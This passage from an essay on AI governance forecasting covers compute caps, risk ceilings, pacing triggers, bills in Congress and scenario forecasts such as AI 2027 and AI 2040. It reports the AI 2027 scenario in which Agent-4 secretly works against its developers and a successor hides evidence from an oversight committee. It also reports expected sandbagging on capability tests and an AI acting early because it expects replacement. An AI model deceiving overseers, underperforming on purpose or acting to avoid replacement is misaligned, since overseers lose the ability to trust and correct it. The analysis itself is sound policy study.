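All these figures are uncertain. Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The figures for the 60–90 day wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays to TED-AI are longer than the wait because each model helps to build the next, so the lost time accumulates. The pretraining delay has little effect because the company's other research continues.

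In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, to get the immediate effect of a cap and the longer-term effect of a lag. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also favours limits on research compute. It finds significant downsides in the alternatives, including data-centre moratoria, taxes on AI output and six-month pauses in training.

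These estimates assume that companies obey. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on research inputs requires checks on compute, even if the limit doesn't mention compute, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Under the proposed system, companies would record every job their chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. In the full web version of the November proposal, Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

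### Whether a risk cap and a deadline can both hold

A government that adopts a risk cap promises to keep danger below a limit and to end the slowdown before a rival can take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures to work out when a government can keep both promises.

The model covers takeoff, the period from the full automation of coding to TED-AI. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so takeoff can last at most 30 months.

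Running a powerful model and training a stronger one are both hazardous, and safety research produces knowledge that reduces both hazards. With the usual 5% of compute, a month of safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Moving all compute to safety research gives it 20 times as much but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, partly because of diminishing returns. At that maximum rate, the hazard halves every 2.94 months.

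The minimum productivity of safety research follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.
2. Safety research therefore has to divide the hazard by about 57, which takes 5.84 halvings.
3. At 2.94 months each, the halvings take at least 17.2 months.
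4. If safety research is only a fraction *p* as productive as assumed, they take 17.2/*p* months. This fits into 30 months only if *p* is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57.

If productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed level, no rule can keep both promises. Even at 0.57, the company would have to spend all its compute on safety for 30 months, leaving none to build the final model. In one workable policy Gan considers, the company spends the first year only on safety and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, development needs 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. At that level it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received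 over five years.

### Which of Gan's inputs are judgments

The 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and the year of permissible delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also guessed that a risk cap could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would produce that reduction. The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of an unmeasured number. Other inputs, such as how compute is divided at full speed and how much extra compute speeds up research, are illustrative.

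The result depends considerably on these judgments. With the same ceiling, a six-month limit on delay would raise the minimum productivity to 0.72, and a two-year limit would lower it to 0.41. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States' real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research, which suggests that it could accept a longer delay.

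The 75% figure matters less than it seems to. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. The minimum stays at 0.57 if the government lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, but falls to about 0.35 if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk is 25%.

A timeline forecast also depends on when a risk cap starts to slow development. At full speed, Gan's hazard stays below the ceiling until month 13, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A company that slowed down only when it reached the ceiling would pass the early milestones on time and the final ones late. A fixed share of compute has the opposite pattern, since most of the time it adds comes at lower capability levels. The AI Futures Project considered this a serious drawback in August, because extra time is most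 valuable when AI is most powerful.

A rule can also make AI safer without delaying it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that moving compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing any capability date. Forecasters should count a required minimum share of compute for safety research as slowing AI only if some of that compute comes from research that makes AI more capable.

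### What should trigger a slowdown

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a rule that would take effect only if AI research became dangerously automated. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources to serving more customers, developing new applications or making automated research safer. The rule's effect on the date of AGI would depend on how large these incentives were compared with the gain from being first.

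Under Amodei's proposal, a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" would trigger a 60- to 90-day wait before research use, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, whereas Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland thinks this would take many years.

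The delay depends on how the law defines "significantly". A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait, and Lifland's estimates of the delay would then be too high.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick all companies could share. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the accompanying plan by Altman and Brockman, which would require companies to put safeguards in place before each step up.

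Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and usually report its logarithm, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next fragment of text was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 for the later models. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not pass a first limit until they could monitor their AI's behaviour well enough to meet a concrete standard.

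Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

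Each company also tests its models on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. A shared test would fix this, but a company could make its model look weaker than it is by keeping similar text out of pretraining and adding it later. The AI Futures Project would instead combine many benchmarks, some private. It expects companies to try to make their models underperform on these tests, but thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the same tasks.

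| Proposal | Trigger variable | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | Full automation of coding, then measured capability | Less compute for capability research |
| AI Futures Project, risk cap | Assessors' estimate of monthly risk | Slower development or better safeguards |
| IFP | Danger from automated AI research | Incentives to move resources elsewhere |
| Amodei | A significantly more capable model | Wait before research use |
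| OpenAI | Perplexity | No further step until safeguards meet a standard |

The easiest triggers to measure are the least closely connected to danger. Anyone with the test data can calculate perplexity, but it did not distinguish GPT-4o from o1. An estimate of monthly risk measures what the government cares about, but it depends on the opinions of assessors, whom the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure. A government could also use such estimates to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project called a risk cap the ideal in August, but by November it was arguing that caps on research compute were a better way to begin.

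### The bills in Congress

No federal law yet contains any of these triggers. Hashim and colleagues' *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three proposals that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December | Main requirement | Could it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator blocks a model |
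| MONITOR Act | Proposed, not law | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Yes, if approval is slow or companies need the revenue |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | Yes, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. Under the version that the think tank FAI analysed, a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report to the government every six months. Revenue and spending are easy to verify, but six months between reports is a long time near AGI. In Gan's scenario, a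 company at full speed makes more than two thirds of the capability gain from automated coding to TED-AI in the last six months, so almost all of that gain could happen between two reports.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a rule for pacing AI, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it is signed. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the fast world, they would still begin 15 months before AGI.

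Companies and politicians also disagree about what a federal law should replace. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that federal rules should be a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. Pacing would then depend less on Congress, since a state could tighten its own rules after an incident even if the federal threshold stayed the same.

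### Whether existing law allows pacing

The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the government could already require companies to pace development with almost no preparation. A reader replied in the AI Futures Project's comments that no existing law gives an agency that power. No statute mentions the allocation of compute, frontier training or limits on capability, and the two most likely substitutes fit badly:

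- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way. Nobody has used it to pace a technology either.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government direct factories to produce more of something. Using it to make data centres do less would turn its purpose around.

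Even if a suitable law already exists, an agency usually takes 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and a judge could then suspend it. Passing a new law first would take longer. The reader noted that Congress took about 15 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis and about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed, and that both followed disasters with obvious victims. The reader estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule.

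With that lag, a rule begun today would be ready only after AGI in the fast world, whatever its threshold. In the slow world, it would be ready between a third and half of the way to AGI, in time for any threshold reached after that.

Other readers thought this too pessimistic. One observed that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the executive branch had already given AI companies orders in 2026 without a law written for that purpose. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only partly supports this argument. It used an export law to restrict who could use the models, so it does not show that a court would let the government limit their training.

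Commenters also worried about enforcement. The inspections that pacing requires currently depend on the companies' consent, which a company could withdraw as soon as an audit might delay a training run. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of access. The reader who raised the legal objection did not conclude that pacing was hopeless, but advised its supporters to get a bill drafted first because that step would take the longest.

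## How scenario forecasts portray backlash

Whether a law arrives in time depends partly on how voters, companies and presidents react to particular events. Forecasters can describe those reactions with a rule, such as a trigger function, or in a scenario, which is a story about one possible future. A forecaster chooses a rule once and a computer applies it in thousands of simulations, whereas a scenario's author decides at each step how people react. Readers of a scenario can see its political assumptions and argue with them, but they seldom learn how likely the author thinks each one is.

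The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, eight months before its numerical model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors wrote it one period at a time, describing what they thought would most likely happen next. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They meant it as a prediction, though they considered 2027 only the most likely single year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later.

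### AI 2027, event by event

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to AGI, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its models, called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, to build the next one. People object to AI several times, but nothing they do slows OpenBrain down until October 2027.

| Date in the story | Trigger | Response | Why OpenBrain keeps going |
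|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI takes over junior programmers' work | 10,000 people protest in Washington | AI also creates jobs, and shares rise 30% in a year |
| February 2027 | Officials learn how well an unreleased model can hack, and China steals it | Tighter security | The President's advisers, who lead technology companies, argue against nationalisation |
| July 2027 | Rival American companies fall behind | They ask for rules to slow OpenBrain | The President already supports OpenBrain |
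| August 2027 | Far more Americans disapprove of OpenBrain than approve | Job training and unemployment insurance | The White House fears losing to China |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a safety memo | Subpoenas, foreign demands for a pause, and government oversight | A committee has to decide |

The memo concerns Agent-4, an AI that does research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. After the leak, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The government amends an existing contract to quickly set up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The story then splits according to how the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

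In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor that hides evidence that might alarm the committee. In November, China offers major concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. Senior officials soon depend so heavily on the new AI that losing it would feel disabling. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone.

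In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds an AI whose reasoning people can read. The new AI speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. But the President gets the five next-largest American AI companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, a month after primary elections in which voters mostly want AI to stop.

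The endings differ in whether humans survive, but the vote that separates them changes the arrival of superintelligence by only four months. Even in the slowdown ending, no law limits AI development, though Congress sends a few payments to workers who have lost their jobs.

### Why the responses fail

Most of the responses, such as job training and tighter security, are not aimed at development in the first place.

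In AI 2027, the public also learns of Agent-4 late, through a leak in October, a month after it appears. With Agent-4, OpenBrain's algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, so that month contains roughly four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives two months after the leak. Italy's block on ChatGPT, a fast response for a regulator, came about four months after the chatbot's release. Only a body that already has authority over OpenBrain can act within two months, and half or more of its members might want the company to win.

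The committee also votes under race pressure. DeepCent is two months behind, so even members who believe the safety researchers have to weigh a possible AI takeover against a likely Chinese lead.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht disputes the part of the story in which the President ignores demands for regulation after OpenBrain releases a cheap AI that can do remote office work. The Trump administration promised voters jobs, and Leicht thinks it would very probably crack down if AI took those jobs. If it did not, a rival such as the Democratic candidate in 2028 or a state government could win votes by promising a crackdown.

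Leicht also doubts that a government racing China would keep putting research first. An AI impressive enough to race for would be immediately useful to the army, so the government would want compute to run it and would have less compute left to develop the next one.

In the scenario, race pressure wins mainly because the White House believes it would lose catastrophically to China if it stopped. Continuing is also easy at home because the stock market is booming and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones. The President is therefore ignoring bad polls and fear of job losses more than actual mass unemployment. Leicht's objection would be stronger if millions of people were already out of work.

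Backlash also needs time to take effect. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives before the first presidential primary of 2028, so a rival candidate could change policy only if the President worried about the challenge beforehand.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, major government intervention is unlikely before a company has built an automated research engineer, but governments will consider extreme measures after that. The group has run its role-playing exercise more than 30 times, and most runs end in superintelligence. The exercise is weak evidence about backlash because every run starts in April 2027, when a company has already built a superhuman programmer, and so leaves out anything voters might have done before then.

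Other forecasters gave politics more weight. FutureSearch, which supplied independent forecasts for the project, expected superhuman programmers to arrive later than the authors did, partly because of government intervention. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), an alternative story on the group's blog, describes a stronger reaction. An AI called Neuro-2 causes deaths, and people already angry about unemployment protest in several states. Its maker withdraws it, and Congress passes a long-debated bill. The law requires companies to give the government their models for security testing and funds safety research. It doesn't limit training, so even if Congress acts within weeks, it may not change the pace of development.

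### The story and the events of 2026

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's first year with actual events. On quantifiable measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from mid 2028 to mid 2030. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The group's November forecasts give earlier dates, with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, as in the story. The grading is little help in judging the story's political predictions, because the story's chapters on 2025 are about unreliable AI agents and giant data centres and contain no backlash.

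The chapters on 2026 and early 2027 are easier to compare with real politics. In the story, AI is only fifth on the administration's list of priorities until February 2027, when a model's hacking ability moves it to second. In reality, the same trigger changed the Trump administration's attitude ten months earlier, after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The story also correctly predicted that officials would respond first with security measures.

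The scenario was less accurate about who would object and how. Its account of late 2026 includes a protest about jobs, but no midterm campaign about AI and no votes against data centres. In the scenario, only companies that are losing the race ask for regulation, but in September 2026 the leaders of the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development, and Anthropic was ahead at the time. The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in from the companies involved, not from a whistleblower as in the scenario.

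The story may also exaggerate how much people will care about AI. Around the midterms, under 0.5% of voters in one poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Pollsters word such questions differently, but the share would have to rise about fortyfold in eleven months to reach the story's 20% by October 2027.

American politicians have competed for votes by promising to act on AI, as Leicht expected. Leicht's central claim remains untested because, with unemployment at 4.0%, no president has yet had to choose between preventing mass job losses and staying in the race with China.

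### AI 2040, a plan in the form of a story

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do. *Plan A* assumes that AI companies would otherwise have built superintelligence in 2030, and that the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Politics enters the story mainly through the presidential election of 2028. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. AI then becomes the main issue of the campaign, and the candidates argue over five plans:

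- **Plan D:** race at full speed, which is the default.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months but stay ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** slow down a little and hold China back, for example with export controls or sabotage.
- **Plan A:** agree with China to develop AI slowly and openly, with inspections.
- **Plan S:** agree to shut development down.

The authors leave open who wins, but the winner chooses Plan A. Under Plan A, companies have to publish their research, and foreign inspectors watch the data centres where the companies train models. Each country can also disable the new data centres if the agreement collapses, because otherwise the race would restart with far more compute than before. The authors guess that ten times as much compute would make research about three times as fast.

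Plan A would not save most people's jobs. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have paid work in the story by 2036–37, and the government supports the rest with a dividend paid from AI profits. Voters who wanted a slowdown to keep their jobs would lose them even with one, about a decade from now, and the agreement would have to hold despite their disappointment.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that it is still good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably won't listen.

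Kokotajlo has revised the estimate once, after the Hugging Face incident. In a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A, an agreement with China, from 15% to 18% and cut the chance of Plan D, full-speed racing, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures. The remaining seven percentage points must have gone to other outcomes, such as a short slowdown by the United States alone.

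The incident may not explain the whole change, since a letter on pacing from AI company employees also encouraged Kokotajlo. The figures also predate the company leaders' statements in September and the midterms. But they are a rare case of a forecaster putting numbers on how a warning shot changed the political outlook.

Kokotajlo's one regret about the story was that almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is more likely to come first, because many Americans want it whatever China does. The group therefore seems to have underestimated domestic politics in two successive stories. It wrote both for officials who think about China, and may have given too little attention to voters with other concerns.

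### Scenarios without the government's own policy

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five short stories. The office, which advises the British government, wrote them so that officials could test a policy against several futures. It therefore left out anything the British government might do, and it gave no probabilities.

To construct them, the office scored each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertain factors:

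- AI's capability
- how widely companies and countries share access to the best models
- security
- adoption
- the loss of jobs to AI
- cooperation between countries

Public opposition is considerable in the Slow Burn scenario. Populist parties campaign against AI, and some organisations avoid using it in health care, education and criminal justice. AI progress also slows, but the office attributes this to shortages of compute and data and to the limits of current designs. Backlash restricts the use of AI without slowing its development. Opposition is strong even though Slow Burn has the lowest possible score for job losses. Similarly, American voters turned against data centres before AI had put many people out of work.

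The Transformation Economy scenario deals most directly with economic disruption. From 2029 AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, and businesses adopt it quickly because it saves money. By 2030 it has displaced a large proportion of information workers. AI systems are generally safe, so accidents provoke little reaction. The tension comes from lost jobs and from profits that mostly go abroad, while Britain becomes more dependent on the United States.

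A British government could respond by taxing AI, compensating workers or restricting how employers use it. These measures would do little to slow an American company unless Britain were a large part of its market. Job losses could therefore cause the most anger in countries that have little control over frontier development. Legislation would also come late. If the losses begin in 2029 and a law takes two years to pass, it passes in 2031, when AI can already do most remote work.

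The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. Regulation or backlash triggered by rising capability would work against this. The office notes that public trust could become one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention. But intervention is outside the scope of the exercise, so a forecaster using these scenarios would have to add the political response.

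### How much two votes can change

The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same facts and diverge because two of the ten committee members change sides. A reader who saw only the race ending might conclude that backlash cannot stop a determined company, while someone who saw only the other ending might conclude that one newspaper story can stop it.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive such a vote is to members' views. If each of the ten members independently has a 40% chance of voting to slow down, and a tie means carrying on, the committee slows down 17% of the time. If each member's chance rises to 60%, it slows down 63% of the time. Real members would influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a few bad polls or a second leak might make a difference of this size.

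The effect on the date of superintelligence depends on how long a delay the vote causes. If the vote caused a four-month delay, as in *AI 2027*, the change from 17% to 63% would raise the average delay from under one month to about two and a half. If it caused a ten-year delay, as in *AI 2040*, the same change would raise the average from 20 months to more than six years. Forecasters who argue about whether politicians will act can easily overlook how strong the action would be.

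A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. Before the vote in *AI 2027*, the President decides against nationalisation, OpenBrain's rivals fail to get their regulation, voters accept benefits instead of a slowdown, American diplomats turn down Chinese approaches, someone leaks the memo and the government sets up the committee. If each of these six steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have only a 26% chance, even though each step was the most likely outcome at the time.

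The authors know this, and they invited readers to write their own versions. Kokotajlo argues that plans for handling AI often prove unworkable once someone works them out in detail. He points to Japanese officers who war-gamed the Battle of Midway in advance. In one game, the player commanding the American fleet ambushed the Japanese from the north. The officers dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know they were coming, and they lost the real battle in much the same way. A scenario is useful for finding such assumptions, provided its authors then take the alternatives seriously. Scenario authors could do this for backlash by giving a probability at each political turning point, as Kokotajlo did for Plans A and D.

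Scenarios can also influence the politics they describe. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that people have taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China, when its subject is the danger of building AI carelessly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, similarly argued that so much talk of a race in *AI 2040* strengthens a harmful idea. He thinks it is hardly a race, since a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo thought Ngo might be right. If so, a story in which fear of China defeats every attempt to slow down AI could make officials more afraid of China and real attempts less likely to succeed.

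## Whether brakes are likelier when AGI is near

In *AI 2027*, people try harder to restrain OpenBrain as AGI approaches, but the deciding vote moves superintelligence by only four months. Whether brakes become likelier near AGI is therefore really four questions:

1. Does an attempt to slow AI development become likelier?
2. Does an attempt become likelier to succeed, meaning that a law or agreement takes effect and companies obey it?
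3. Does a successful brake still arrive before AGI?
4. How long does it then delay AGI?

The answers can differ. The table uses invented figures to compare a year when AGI is ten years away with one when it is two years away.

| | AGI ten years away | AGI two years away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt that year | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 40% |
| Chance that a successful brake arrives before AGI | 90% | 30% |
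| Chance of a brake in time | 9% | 7% |
| Average delay from such a brake | 1 year | 2 years |
| Expected delay | 1.1 months | 1.7 months |

Attempts to slow AI progress are three times as likely when AGI is near, but a brake is slightly less likely to take effect in time. The expected delay is still longer, because the figures are based on the assumption that a frightened government acts more drastically.

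Hardly anyone has tried to slow frontier AI by law or treaty, so there is little evidence on whether such efforts succeed. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States approached China now. China is behind, so almost any delay would suit it, but it has a reputation as a difficult negotiating partner, and Alexander expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. His estimate deliberately excludes scenarios in which frightening accidents have changed the government's mind. Those scenarios may be more likely near AGI, and talks might go better in them.

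The length of the delay depends on who acts. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) links the time available for safety work to political will. Strong international cooperation could provide about 10 years, and the American government could provide 1–3 years. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead of 2–9 months.

A rule that slows progress causes less delay the later it starts, but a complete pause can cause more. Suppose a pause lasts five years and then collapses, by which time companies have ten times the compute and do research three times as fast, as *AI 2040* guesses. If AGI was three years away when the pause began, the remaining work then takes one year, and the net delay is three years. If AGI was six months away, the remaining work takes two months, and the net delay is four years and eight months. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that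 compute might grow a hundredfold before a deal broke down, which would cut the three-year delay further.

Temporary measures do not always end on schedule. Biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them under safety rules within a couple of years, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 led to the closure of all the country's reactors.

### If alarm keeps growing

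Most of the argument that brakes get stronger as AGI approaches comes from Barnett and Leicht. Barnett expects more capable AI to provoke a stronger response, and Leicht expects faster progress to do the same.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses, which Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Over 70% thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035, meaning that major countries would follow common, enforceable rules. Only 9% thought it would make little difference. Fewer respondents, 44%, expected protests to make governance more coherent, and 35% expected them to have little effect. However, common rules would not necessarily slow AI, and more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented in 2035 anyway.

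The view that brakes are likelier when AGI is near depends most on people seeing alarming failures while there is still time to respond. People saw such failures with cars and guns, whose early versions caused manageable harm. The strongest objection, which appears in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, is that AI might make five years' progress in one and skip the intermediate failures that would have provoked regulation.

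Alexander puts the chance of a sufficiently alarming failure at 50%, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as terrorism did after September 2001 or COVID-19 did in March 2020. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that. Such a disaster could happen if an AI were clever enough to plan something terrible but too erratic to wait until nobody could stop it. Even a rational AI might act early if it expected its developer to replace it soon. But people may be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, so a company could build superintelligence in a laboratory before any such disaster happens.

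The 50% covers the whole period before a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander's median estimate puts that point ten years after AGI. The chance of such a shock before AGI should therefore be lower than 50%, which weakens the case for expecting a shock to produce a brake in time.

### If the pressure to continue grows faster

Brakes could instead weaken as AGI approaches, because dependence on AI and the pressure to race grow and, if Patel is right, companies stop showing the public their best models.

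A successful pause may have become harder to arrange for the same reasons. In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop where one group imagined how a lasting pause might come about. In its scenario, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty banning the largest training runs. China resists at first, then joins in return for access to chips. The group assumed that China was at least five years behind and that only four organisations could train the most advanced models. The AI Futures Project now estimates the American lead at four to eight months, so China would need much less help to keep competing.

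But the position holds only if these pressures grow faster than fear does, and the people under the most pressure to continue may also be the most afraid. In 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies called for slower development while their revenues were rising. I find this the strongest objection, although the companies have so far given up little.

Kokotajlo makes a similar point about governments. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A president who believed this would want a deal even while winning the race. Rivals have cooperated quickly before. The United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies during the Second World War, and their staffs coordinated constantly even as the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb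 project. But they became allies only after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. The comparison works for AI only if both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy before it defeats them.

### If there is a window

A third view is that brakes are most likely partway to AGI, because AI is at first too weak to alarm many people and by the end too much depends on it. Callander's account of a policymaker who learns slowly while the industry gains power fits this view.

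For brakes to become likelier as AGI nears, alarm has to spread before dependence on AI and race pressure become strong. In the United States, all three have overlapped. AI accounted for about a third of economic growth in the same year that candidates of both parties campaigned on its harms.

The view also treats "the government" as one actor whose willingness to act rises and falls, which is its main weakness. Voters and legislators act slowly, so their best chance may well come early. Presidents and security agencies can act within days, and they may be most willing at the very end, when the danger is clearest to them.

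The AI Futures Project expects governments to intervene late, with major action unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. Its role-playing exercise begins at about that point, and in some runs governments are still "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company.

*AI 2027* itself puts superintelligence only eight months after that point, so a brake that began then would have to be an order or an emergency deal. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came earlier than this view suggests, but it did not restrict training. The overall hazard might therefore peak twice, early for laws and late for emergency orders.

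### A worked example

To see how much the counter-pressure matters, suppose the hazard of a brake is 3*C* per unit of capability, with capability *C* again running from 0 to 1. The cumulative hazard is then 1.5, so the chance of a brake before AGI is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%.

If dependence and race pressure grow with capability and reduce the hazard to 3*C*(1 − *C*), the hazard peaks halfway to AGI, like the earlier one that dependence reduced. It adds up to 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of a brake before AGI. The table also includes a hazard of 1 − *C*, which falls from the start but has the same total and so gives the same chance. All these numbers are illustrative.

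| Hazard per unit of capability | Chance of a brake before AGI | Share of the hazard in the last quarter | Chance of a brake in the last quarter, if none came earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*C* (strengthens) | 78% | 44% | 48% |
| 3*C*(1 − *C*) (peaks) | 39% | 16% | 8% |
| 1 − *C* (weakens) | 39% | 6% | 3% |

The final column matters most to someone who is three quarters of the way to AGI and has seen no brake. If the hazard is still rising, the chance of a brake is about even. If the hazard peaked halfway, the most likely time for a brake has passed, and the lack of one so far lowers the chance of getting one at all.

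The ranking changes if a response takes two years to slow development. If AGI is three years away, only a response that begins in the first third of that period can slow development before AGI arrives.

| Hazard | Chance of a brake in time, AGI in 3 years | Chance of a brake in time, AGI in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens | 15% | 65% |
| Peaks | 12% | 37% |
| Weakens | 24% | 38% |

In the fast case, the weakening hazard is the most likely to produce a brake in time, because it is strongest at the start. The strengthening hazard is twice as likely to set off a response before AGI, but most of those responses come too late. For someone who expects AGI in three years, the current strength of political pressure therefore matters more than whether it will keep rising.

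### What this does to the earliest dates

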